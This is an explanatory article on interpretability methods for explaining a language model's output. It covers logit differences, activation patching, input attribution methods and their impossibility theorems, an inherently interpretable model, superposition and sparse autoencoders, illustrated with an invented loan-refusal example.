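# Explaining why a large language model gave a particular output: what interpretability methods can show and what they cannot

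## What would count as explaining an output

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes the text that follows, one piece at a time. Developers design a training process that produces the rules for this computation, instead of writing the rules themselves. In almost all cases they do not understand the result, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues noted in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Interpretability research tries to recover what a model has learned and how it works, and part of the field tries to explain why a model gave a particular output. An explanation of an output states what in the prompt (the text that goes into the model), the model or its training led to that output.

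### How a model produces one token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which can be whole words or, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes, smaller pieces of words. It converts each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers. Each position in the text then has its own vector, called the residual stream, and most of the calculation consists of adding to it.

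The additions come from a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, an early model that turns up in many interpretability experiments, has 12 of them. Each layer contains two kinds of component:

- Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a weight for every token up to that point, takes information from each in proportion to its weight, and adds the mixture to the residual stream. In this way the vector for "payment" can come to include the fact that the word before it was "missed".
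- The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a table of learned numbers to get a longer list of values, passes each value through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies again to get an update for the residual stream. The values in the longer list are the MLP's neurons.

Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as a sum:

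residual stream after the layer = residual stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The MLP takes the vector as input after the attention heads have added their outputs to it. The final vector equals the token's starting vector plus everything the components added across all the layers. Much interpretability work relies on this, because an analyst can split the sum into each component's contribution. Some current models don't use a plain sum. In Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot whose parameters anyone can download, each layer takes as input a learned, weighted combination of the starting vector, summaries of earlier blocks of layers and the running total of the current block. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) reports at most nine of these sources at any point.

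After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more table to get a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. A sampling step then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature makes the draw more or less random. The new token is added to the text, and the calculation runs again for the next one.

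### Why the full calculation is not an explanation

Anyone who runs a downloadable model can record every number in this process. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the learned numbers, also called weights) and uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to its Hugging Face page. Each parameter used requires roughly one multiplication, so a person who checked one multiplication a second would need about 3,300 years to check the multiplications for a single token.

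Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argued that the weights and elementary operations of a trained network already describe it completely, yet nobody they knew felt they understood how it worked. They thought this description was not compact enough to give understanding. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules cannot be beaten. Nobody has found a similarly short list of rules for Go, and Lillicrap and Kording suspected that networks with broad human-level abilities would be at least as hard to compress.

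Their argument concerns whole networks. An explanation of one output can be much shorter, since it needs to cover only what mattered for that output. Sharkey and colleagues also set a more practical standard, under which people understand a network's decision-making when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) points out that an explanation with perfect fidelity and completeness would equal the original model. Any explanation that a person can read therefore leaves something out, and someone has to check whether the missing part mattered.

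### A lending example and the logit difference

In an invented example, a lender gives a language model short loan applications and asks for a one-word answer, APPROVE or REFUSE. One applicant is a bus driver who earns £31,000 a year, has lived at her address for eight months, missed one card payment last spring and wants to borrow £8,000. The model answers REFUSE. Later figures about her case are also invented.

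An analyst first needs a number to explain, usually the logit difference, which is one answer's score (its logit) minus that of a named alternative. If REFUSE has a logit of 14.2 and APPROVE has 12.6 (assuming that each word is a single token), the logit difference is 1.6. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) notes that this difference equals the log-odds between the two answers. The model therefore makes REFUSE about five times as likely as APPROVE, since e^1.6 ≈ 5. A difference of 0 would mean the two answers are equally likely, and a negative difference would favour APPROVE.

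If the two words share nearly all the probability, REFUSE has about 83% and APPROVE 17%. At the ordinary sampling temperature of 1, the lender would approve the same bus driver in about one run out of six, so any single answer is partly due to chance. Methods that explain logits can explain these probabilities, but not which word was sampled in a particular run.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used the logit difference to test GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit difference between the right and the wrong name averaged 3.56. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) converts a nearly identical figure into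 odds of about 35 to 1. In the 2022 test, the right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but its average probability was only 49% because other words were also possible. The logit difference does not account for those other words, so it cannot explain why the lender's model answered with one of the two permitted words at all.

The explanation of an output can depend on how the output is measured. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports experiments on how GPT-2 XL recalls facts about a named subject. In one set-up, the last token of the subject's name had 1.74 times the effect of the middle tokens on probability, but 0.77 times their effect on logit difference. Because the choice of measure changed which tokens mattered more, an explanation has to state which quantity it explains.

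Kimi K3 always writes reasoning text before it answers, so even a one-word answer such as REFUSE depends on many earlier tokens, each of which was also sampled. Barez and colleagues note that most methods for tracing internal steps deal with one specific token, and that summarising a computation spread over many tokens remains hard.

### What people ask about an output

"Why did the model refuse her?" can mean at least four things.

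| Question | In the lending case | Who tends to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of the input mattered? | Was it the missed payment, the address or the income? | Auditor, affected person |
| By what steps did the model reach the answer? | Did it compute something like affordability, or respond to the single word "missed"? | Engineer |
| What would have changed the answer? | Would a request for £5,000 have succeeded? | Affected person |
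| Where did the model learn this? | Which training texts taught it to treat a recent move as a risk? | Engineer, auditor |

The last column is only a rough guide. Engineers use explanations to find faults and to justify outputs to others, according to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), while the needs of affected people vary with their expertise and situation. In credit, for example, an applicant in most jurisdictions has some right to be told the reason for a decision, while the supervisor, according to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), wants to know whether the stated reason actually determined the decision.

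Correct answers to two of these questions can name different factors. Suppose the bus driver's logit difference would have been −0.5 without the missed payment and −0.2 with a request for £5,000. The missed payment mattered more, but she can change only the amount she requests. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) describes how people affected by a decision often want an explanation so that they can seek recourse or contest the outcome. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) accordingly lists "why not", "what if" and "how to be that" as question types, along with "why".

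Some questions can't be answered by looking inside the model. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* draws on interviews with 20 designers, which yielded more than 50 user questions about 16 applications, including how well a system performs and what a user can do with its output. For *Information That Matters* (2024), people with no AI background asked their own questions about decision systems, and researchers answered them aloud. The study singles out information about intention as relevant to those people. An analyst could trace every step inside the lender's model without learning why the lender chose to use it.

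### Changing something and observing the result

The two alternative figures for the bus driver come from changing her application and running the model again. Such a change is an intervention, and its effect is the original score minus the new score. The effect is 1.6 − (−0.5) = 2.1 for the missed payment and 1.8 for the smaller loan.

Researchers can intervene inside the model in the same way. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) take the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". They first run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations, the numbers it computes internally for that input. They then run the Colosseum prompt and overwrite a chosen activation with its saved Louvre value. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. Both prompts are in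 English and state a location, so the experiment does not identify the parts of the model that handle those shared features. Other kinds of ablation and patching use different replacement values.

If changing a factor doesn't change the output, that is only weak evidence that the factor was irrelevant. A second model might refuse any application that shows a missed payment, a recent move, or both. If an applicant has both, deleting one leaves the other, so the answer stays REFUSE even though either one is enough to cause a refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same problem for a model's internal parts. Breaking parts one at a time shows which are necessary, restoring them one at a time shows which are sufficient, and the two methods can identify different parts.

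### One output or a behaviour in general

An explanation of the bus driver's refusal is local, meaning that it covers one output. The claim that the lender's model penalises recent moves is general, so testing it takes many applications. Sharkey and colleagues trace these two kinds of explanation to separate lines of research, one on why a model made a particular decision and the other on how it solves a whole class of problems.

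Neither kind of explanation can replace the other. A model that usually penalises recent moves may have refused this applicant for a different reason, and even a perfect account of her refusal could not show whether the model treats men and women alike. So an auditor looking for discrimination needs the general explanation, while the bus driver needs the local one.

General explanations also hold only for the range of inputs researchers examined. Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" in sentences of a fixed pattern. When they inserted an extra sentence that mentioned Mary again ("Mary had a good day"), the average logit difference between "Mary" and "John" fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the share of cases in which "John" had the higher logit rose from 0.7% to 23%. Their analysis had not covered sentences like these, and they did not fully understand the model's behavior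 on them.

### Four tests of an explanation

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computed, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation sounds. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that a fluent, persuasive explanation can still miss the computation that influenced the output. This does harm in credit, for example, because a fluent reason with no basis persuades people more than the correct one, according to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*.

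Nobody can look up the true reason for an output, so researchers have to test an explanation's faithfulness through its predictions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines a set of scores as faithful if it predicts the observed effects of interventions within a stated tolerance, provided that training prepared the model for the altered inputs or states. If an explanation assigns 2.1 to the missed payment and 0.1 to the address, deleting each should shift the logit difference by about that much. It must also be possible for an explanation to fail the test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points to methods that produce the same explanations even after researchers randomise the model's weights, and so explain nothing about the model. Faithfulness comes in degrees, and *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes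 faithfulness to a model's outputs from faithfulness to its steps. A simple scorecard might agree with the lender's model on every application but use completely different steps.

An explanation is complete to the extent that it includes what influenced the output. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) treats omitting influential factors and citing irrelevant ones as separate forms of unfaithfulness. In its opening example, a model has to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and it puts 74% on the woman. An explanation that mentions only her problem-solving skills is incomplete if her sex influenced that figure, and unsound if her skills did not.

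An explanation can reproduce the output well and still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all but 26 of GPT-2 small's attention heads with averages, and the model kept 87% of its logit difference. They then removed groups of heads from both this subset and the full model to test whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the groups were chosen at random, but when a search procedure picked groups to expose a gap, the two differed by as much as 3.09, against an original logit difference of 3.56. This shows that components outside the 26 heads could also perform part of the task.

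Analysts agree when they study the same output of the same model and reach the same explanation, even if their random seeds and settings differ. Barez and colleagues call this stability, and they report that different ways of scoring the input can give substantially different explanations of one prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that several mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so two analysts who disagree may both have worked correctly. But their explanations are of little help to an applicant if one says her missed payment was decisive and the other says her address was. Agreement doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful either, because two analysts who use the same flawed method will share its errors.

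An explanation is intelligible if the person who receives it can understand and use it. Barez and colleagues propose measuring intelligibility by comparing how accurately people predict the model's output on new inputs with and without the explanation. The result depends on who the people are. Non-experts have difficulty with explanations from specialist interpretability techniques, according to *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). A diagram of two hundred internal parts might help the lender's engineer find a fault but give the bus driver nothing she can act on. She would understand "you missed a payment last spring", even if that was not why the model refused her.

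## Scoring the words of the prompt

One way to explain a refusal is to score each word of the application by how much it contributed to the answer. Researchers call this input attribution, and the scores attribution scores. Analysts usually display them as a heatmap, with darker shading on higher-scoring words. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), Eidt and Feldhus found that 18 computer science students gave the lowest of all their ratings to a heatmap's ease of use.

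### Four ways to calculate a score

In the formulas below, f is the quantity the analyst wants to explain, such as the logit difference between REFUSE and APPROVE.

Leave-one-out, also called occlusion, deletes or blanks out one word and runs the model again:

score of word i = f(full prompt) − f(prompt without word i)

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this works without the model's gradients, so the analyst needs only the output probabilities. A prompt of 1,000 words takes 1,001 runs. Each run also takes longer on a longer prompt, so the total computing time grows at least with the square of the prompt's length.

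Gradient times input avoids the repeated runs. The gradient gives the rate at which f would change if someone nudged each number in a word's vector. The analyst multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the results:

score of word i = sum over k of (x_ik × ∂f/∂x_ik)

Here x_ik is the k-th number in the vector of word i. One forward run and one backward pass (the calculation that produces gradients) are enough to score every word, however long the prompt is. But the analyst needs the model's parameters, and the gradient describes only very small changes to the prompt.

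Integrated gradients covers larger changes. The analyst picks a baseline, which is an input that stands for "nothing here", such as vectors of zeros. The calculation moves in small steps from the baseline to the real prompt and averages the gradient along the way:

score of word i = (x_i − baseline_i) × average of ∂f/∂x_i on the straight line from baseline to prompt

For a vector, the analyst does this for each number and adds up the results. Each step needs its own forward and backward pass, so 16 steps take about 16 times as much computation as gradient times input.

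Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The analyst starts with an empty prompt, adds the words one at a time in some order, and notes how much f changes when word i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over every possible order. Grouping the orders by the set S of words that arrive before word i gives the usual formula, for n words:

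score of word i = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

An exact answer requires computing f for every combination of words or phrases, which takes 1,048,576 runs for 20 phrases and about 10^301 for 1,000 words. Analysts therefore sample some of the orders instead, but even 100 random orders of a 1,000-word prompt take roughly 100,000 runs.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) reports how long several methods took on film reviews that Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, had to label with one word. Gradient times input took 0.63 seconds per review, and integrated gradients with 16 steps took 6.45 seconds. Value Zeroing, which, like leave-one-out, runs the model many times with something blanked out, took 45.2 seconds. Explaining a long answer with gradients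 takes more computation because each output token needs its own backward pass.

### Two phrases, each enough for a refusal

Take the model mentioned earlier, for which either a missed payment or a recent move is enough for a refusal. Let a be 1 if the application mentions a missed payment and 0 if it doesn't, let b do the same for a recent move, and let the logit difference be

f = min(2, −1 + 3(a + b))

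With neither phrase, f is −1 and the model favours APPROVE. With either phrase alone, f is 2. With both, the sum would be 5, but the cap limits f to 2. The bus driver's application has both phrases, and the four methods score them as follows.

- Leave-one-out: without the missed payment, f is still 2, so the missed payment scores 2 − 2 = 0. The recent move also scores 0.
- Gradient times input: the sum of 5 is so far above the cap that a small change in either phrase leaves f at 2. Both gradients are 0, and so are both scores.
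- Integrated gradients: the baseline is an application with neither phrase, and both phrases rise together from 0 to 1. At a fraction t of the way, f = min(2, −1 + 6t), which reaches the cap at t = 0.5. Each gradient is 3 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so each phrase scores 1.5.
- Shapley values: if the missed payment arrives first, it raises f from −1 to 2, a change of 3. If it arrives after the recent move, it adds 0. The average is 1.5, and the recent move gets the same.

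Someone who saw only the zeros would conclude that the model ignored both phrases. The scores of 1.5 are better because they show that the phrases together account for the rise of 3 from −1 to 2, but they don't show that either phrase alone is enough to produce it. The table compares this model with three others that also give the bus driver a logit difference of 2.

| How the model treats the phrases | f with neither / one / both | Leave-one-out | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Shapley |
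|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | −1 / 2 / 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Both are needed | −1 / −1 / 2 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Each adds the same amount | −1 / 0.5 / 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Neither matters | 2 / 2 / 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The second model is f = max(−1, −4 + 3(a + b)) and the third is f = −1 + 1.5a + 1.5b.)

Leave-one-out and gradient times input give the same zeros when either phrase is enough for a rejection as when neither matters. Integrated gradients and Shapley values can't distinguish the first three models, although the difference matters to the applicant. She can win approval by dealing with one phrase if the model rejects her only when both are present, but she has to deal with both if either is enough.

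The scores also depend on the baseline. Suppose the analyst compares the bus driver with an applicant who has moved recently but has never missed a payment. Then f is 2 along the whole path, so integrated gradients gives the missed payment 0 instead of 1.5, even though the model and the application are the same.

To find out whether either phrase is enough on its own, an analyst can run the model on all four combinations of keeping or removing each phrase. This is practical when someone already suspects two particular phrases. With 20 phrases there are 190 pairs to check, and checking them all could still miss an effect that needs three or more phrases.

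### What the impossibility theorems establish

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a similar problem affects neural networks in general. The journal PNAS published the work in 2024. Their theorems apply to any method with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to f for the actual input minus the average of f over the baseline.
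- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, have both properties. Leave-one-out and gradient times input are not complete. In the lending example, their scores add up to 0 instead of 3.

The theorems concern a user who wants to know how f changes when one input changes a little and the others stay fixed. A loan applicant, for example, might ask whether a higher income would raise or lower her chance of refusal. Bilodeau and colleagues make two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary in an interval around its actual value, and that the baseline includes some values outside the range the user is asking about. The second is that, for any behaviour near the actual input, the family of possible models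 includes some that behave that way there and follow functions made of two straight pieces everywhere else. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

Under these assumptions, for any local behaviour and any score, some model in the family has both. The reason is that a complete and linear score depends on the model's behaviour far from the actual input as well as near it. Someone could therefore keep the model fixed near the applicant's income and alter it further away until the income's score took any chosen value. Two models could both give her income a score of 0.7, one with f rising as income rises and the other with f falling. A user who sees only the score has to give the same answer for both. Bilodeau and colleagues express this as

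specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of a correct answer in the two cases, each for the least favourable model. A coin flip gives 0.5 and 0.5, which already reaches the limit.

So a positive score doesn't guarantee that f rises with the input, and a score of zero doesn't guarantee that the input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues point to an analysis of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' measured survival.

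The main theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that one can't rule out a misleading case from the score alone, but not that the score misleads for the particular model a lender has trained. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied typical cases. For a very simple family of one-input functions with randomly drawn coefficients, they proved that the sign of the score gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables (including one on credit approval) and three of images. To find the true answers, they moved one input at a time through 20 values near its original value and recorded the output. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better than guessing on some of the tables, but no method did much better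 than guessing on the images.

The plain gradient does reliably show whether f responds to a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model many times. In their example, a user wants to know whether any of ten inputs affects a model whose output can't change faster than its inputs do. About 20,000 runs would give the user an over 90% chance of detecting an output change of more than 1%, with no false alarms.

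The proof covers inputs that vary along a scale, and its authors expect it to extend to discrete inputs that take more than two values. A phrase that is either present or absent has only two, so the theorem doesn't cover the lending example directly. The table above shows the same kind of failure with two-valued inputs.

### Why methods disagree

Researchers noticed years ago that attribution methods often rank the same inputs differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods widely treated as interchangeable. (Identical rankings have a correlation of 1, and unrelated rankings about 0.) *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examined six methods on BERT-type classifiers, which belong to a family of language models older than today's chatbots. Some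 of the test inputs were artificial strings of full stops and commas. The methods differed in how strongly they favoured particular tokens and positions, and switching to a more modern classifier did not necessarily reduce these biases.

Two methods may be measuring different things, so such figures don't show that the methods are unreliable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats a disagreement as informative only if both methods explain the same output and use the same baseline, path and way of altering the input. In the lending example, leave-one-out gives 0 and integrated gradients gives 1.5, and both are correct answers to different questions. If integrated gradients gave different rankings with the same settings, that would be a fault in the method. The older comparisons mostly didn't separate disagreements between methods that measure different things from faults in a method.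 The applicant still has a problem, because a lender free to choose among methods can pick the one whose result suits it.

Scores can also differ because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) compared models across 24 datasets and found that models with identical predictions can receive substantially different scores. Scores agreed much more between models of the same type, such as two based on decision trees, than between models of different types. The differing scores may all be right, since two models can reach the same decision in different ways. A lender that replaces its model may therefore need to give new reasons for refusals that haven't changed.

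### Tests on language models

Much of this evidence comes from tables, images and older text classifiers. Huang and Chan tested attribution on three models that generate text one token at a time (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B). The tasks included labelling film reviews, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage and continuing biographies.

Their test uses each word's score as a probability. In the keeping version, the score sets the chance that the word stays in the prompt, and the test blanks out the words that don't stay. If the scores are good, the model's output probabilities should remain close to the originals. In the removal version, the test is more likely to blank out words with higher scores, so good scores should change the output probabilities a lot.

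An earlier version of this test was unfair because methods with higher average scores kept more words. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words on average and got a better result (0.132) than integrated gradients (0.089), which kept about 18. Huang and Chan rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of words, and repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95%.

With this correction, integrated gradients beat random scores in the keeping version, averaging 0.50 and 0.46 on the two smaller models against 0.43 and 0.37 for random scores. Results in the removal version were mixed. Integrated gradients averaged 0.864 against 0.779 for random scores on one smaller model, and both averaged 0.499 on the other. On the 70B model, random scores averaged 0.377, slightly ahead of gradient times input at 0.372 and integrated gradients at 0.366. Huang and Chan's method, which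 combines gradients with attention weights, had the best removal average on all three models.

Most methods did better than random scores only when the test kept or removed more than half of the words, but a useful explanation usually picks out a few. Huang and Chan leave open whether the methods put the top words in the wrong order or the model needs more context to do the task.

A simpler test gave somewhat better results. It deletes or restores words in order of their scores, 5% at a time, and measures how often the answer differs from the original. On Llama-3.1-8B, deleting the top-scored words first gave an average of 0.245 for integrated gradients and 0.231 for random scores (higher is better). Restoring them first gave 0.153 and 0.213 (lower is better). The scores therefore contain some information about which words matter, but the measured amount depends on the test.

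Faithfulness also depends on the task. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tested integrated gradients on Llama-3.1-8B and reported a combined faithfulness score of 61.6 for reading comprehension, 14.6 for factual recall and 11.1 for film reviews. The paper's new method scored highest on all three tasks. On a collection of hate-speech examples, *DMDIntel* (2026) found that integrated gradients picked out words whose removal sharply reduced accuracy. But it often picked out only a narrow set of toxic keywords and missed words that mattered because of their context.

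Analysts can also use integrated gradients on a model's internal states. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) reports median rank correlations of 0.58 and 0.68 in two small models between the scores of internal edits and the effects of removing those edits.

Huang and Chan tested three models from 2024 that are far smaller than Kimi K3, so the exact figures may not hold for current systems. Outsiders also cannot use gradient methods when a company keeps its model's parameters private.

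### Inputs the model never saw

Leave-one-out, integrated gradients and Shapley values all use the model's output on a prompt with something missing, and so do most tests of attribution. Deleting "never" from "has never missed a payment" produces a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, so the change in f reflects a new claim about the applicant rather than the absence of the old one. Other deletions leave broken sentences, which are rare in the ordinary text that language models learn from. Blanking out a word usually means replacing its vector with zeros, which did not stand for any word during training. Most points on the path used by integrated gradients are also unlike training inputs, because they blend a word's vector with the baseline.

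Huang and Chan explain that a model's output on such damaged text is unlikely to follow the reasoning it uses on the full sentence. Their own test also blanks out vectors, which they list as a limitation. A poor result in a deletion test may therefore mean that the scores are wrong or that the model responds strangely to the damaged prompt.

An analyst can reduce the damage by substituting natural text. Replacing "missed one card payment last spring" with "made every card payment last year" keeps the application ordinary. The score then compares those two histories, which may be what the applicant wants to know, but someone has to choose the substitute. ReAGent, one of the methods in Huang and Chan's comparison, uses a second language model to propose replacement words. It took 17.5 seconds per review and did worse than integrated gradients in the keeping test on both smaller models.

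### Training a model to handle missing words

The company Guide Labs has proposed changing the model instead of the scoring method. Its paper *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines faithfulness as agreement (the scores predict the effects of interventions) and validity (training prepared the model for the altered inputs). Leave-one-out on an ordinary model achieves agreement for single deletions, because its score is the observed change. It lacks validity if training didn't prepare the model for prompts with missing words.

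Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to meet both conditions. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to predict tokens that have been randomly replaced with a special mask token. The share of masked tokens ranges from small to large during training, and the mask token comes to mean "no information at this position". To score the words of a prompt, Guide Labs uses integrated gradients with the mask token as the baseline. Models that only predict the next token get no such baseline from their training, although the paper cites earlier work that added masking when fine-tuning an existing model.

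Steerling-8B can also attribute its output to concepts. Before it calculates the logits, it rewrites its internal vector as a sum of three parts: contributions from about 33,000 named concepts, contributions from roughly three times as many unnamed ones, and a remainder. The step from this sum to the logits is linear, so each logit splits exactly into the same three parts. An automated system labelled the training text with the named concepts. Eight people rated how well names for 34 of these concepts fitted the words associated with each one. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. In the final model, named and unnamed concepts together account for 89% of the size of the logit contributions, leaving 11% unexplained.

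For the words of the prompt, Steerling-8B comes closer to meeting validity than agreement. The paper defines a word's score as the change in the logit when a mask replaces the word, which is leave-one-out, but the system calculates integrated gradients. The two can differ even with a perfect baseline. In the lending example, masking either phrase alone changes nothing, while integrated gradients gives each phrase 1.5. The paper also says the model was trained on the states along the path from mask to word, but training uses only whole words and whole masks, not blends of them. The paper's four measures of interpretability all concern concepts, and none tests whether a word's score predicts the effect of masking it. Because the model was trained with masks, the lender's analyst could still mask each phrase alone and then both together, with less worry that the model was reacting to a strange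 input.

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens. The main stage took 320 A100 processors about 21 days, or 161,000 processor-hours. Late in that stage, the share of masked tokens rose too high, which lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by roughly a quarter from its peak. A later stage with more varied masking raised the score from 29.8% to 46.4%.

Before instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, ranged from 48.2% for LLaMA2 7B to 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. The gap widened after instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests such as the lender's. Steerling-8B then averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, against 55.4% for LLaMA3 8B and 27.9% for LLaMA2 7B.

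These comparisons mix the effect of the interpretable design with the effect of less training. To separate the two, Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the concept parts, on training budgets that varied about a thousandfold. It found that the concept parts shift the curve of performance against computing power by a small, fixed amount, and that this penalty does not grow with model size. The concept parts make up about 4% of the parameters in an 8-billion-parameter model and a smaller share in larger models.

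## Dividing the model into parts that can be named

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B so that its internal vector splits into named concepts. Ordinary language models have no such built-in names. Input attribution can show a lender that the missed payment mattered, but not whether the model worked out something like affordability or reacted to the single word "missed".

To describe those steps, an analyst has to divide the model into units. Each unit should have a name that correctly predicts when it is active and a measurable effect on later parts of the model. Only a few units should matter for any one output, so that people can follow the explanation. Whole attention heads and MLP blocks are easy to isolate, but *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) points out that each does many unrelated jobs. Neurons are the smallest ready-made units.

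### Why researchers turned away from neurons

One neuron in InceptionV1, an image model, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. An analyst who knows only that the neuron is active can't tell which of the two the model detected.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) offered superposition as an explanation. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction across several neurons instead of a neuron of its own.

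Suppose a model has two neurons and has to record three facts about an applicant. It can use three directions that are 120 degrees apart:

- missed payment = (1, 0)
- recent move = (−0.5, 0.87)
- self-employed = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a fact back, a later part of the model multiplies the two activations by the two numbers of that fact's direction and adds the results. If the missed payment is the only true fact, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5, so ignoring negative readings gives the right answer. If the applicant has also moved recently, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each true fact has half the reading it would have alone. If all three facts are true, they cancel out and every reading is 0. The arrangement therefore works only if the facts rarely occur together. The first neuron's activation depends on all three facts, so naming it after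 any one of them would be incorrect.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which is an observation, from superposition, which is one possible cause of it. The discussion there gives another cause, which is that the observer lacks the concept the neuron tracks. For example, a neuron that tracked entropy would respond both when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix, so it would look polysemantic to anyone who didn't know the concept of entropy.

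### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts are directions, an analyst can try to find them by training an auxiliary network. A sparse autoencoder takes in an activation vector x from one place in the model, such as the residual stream after a particular layer. Its encoder converts x into a much longer list f, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = g(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

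The tables W and offsets b are learned. In the simplest version, g replaces negative values with 0. Each number in f is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training on activations from a large amount of text minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises feature activity, which pushes most features to 0 on any given token. λ sets the balance between them. For each token, the analyst gets a short list of active features with their strengths, plus a remainder, x − x̂, that no feature accounts for.

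An autoencoder that found the three directions in the lending example would reconstruct the first applicant's vector exactly. For the applicant with two of the facts, it would give each fact a strength of 0.5, so the reconstructed vector would be only half as long as the original. A quarter of the original's squared length would remain unexplained, even though the autoencoder had found every concept.

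### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

Sparse autoencoders describe the model's state at one point but not the calculation that leads to the next state, so Ameisen and colleagues consider them a poor fit for tracing the model's steps. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder design, but it takes an MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output, so its features can stand in for the MLP's neurons.

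A cross-layer transcoder covers the whole model at once. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. With x^ℓ for the residual stream at layer ℓ and y^ℓ for the real MLP output there, Ameisen and colleagues define it as

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = sum over ℓ′ from 1 to ℓ of W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) a^ℓ′

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to 0. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

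reconstruction loss = sum over layers of ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖²

sparsity loss = λ × sum over layers and features of tanh(c × ‖W_dec,i‖ × a_i^ℓ)

Here ‖W_dec,i‖ is the length of the vector formed by joining all of feature i's decoder vectors, and c is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so for strongly active features the penalty depends on how many there are and hardly at all on how strong they are. Including the decoder's length stops training from lowering the penalty by shrinking the activations and enlarging the decoder to compensate.

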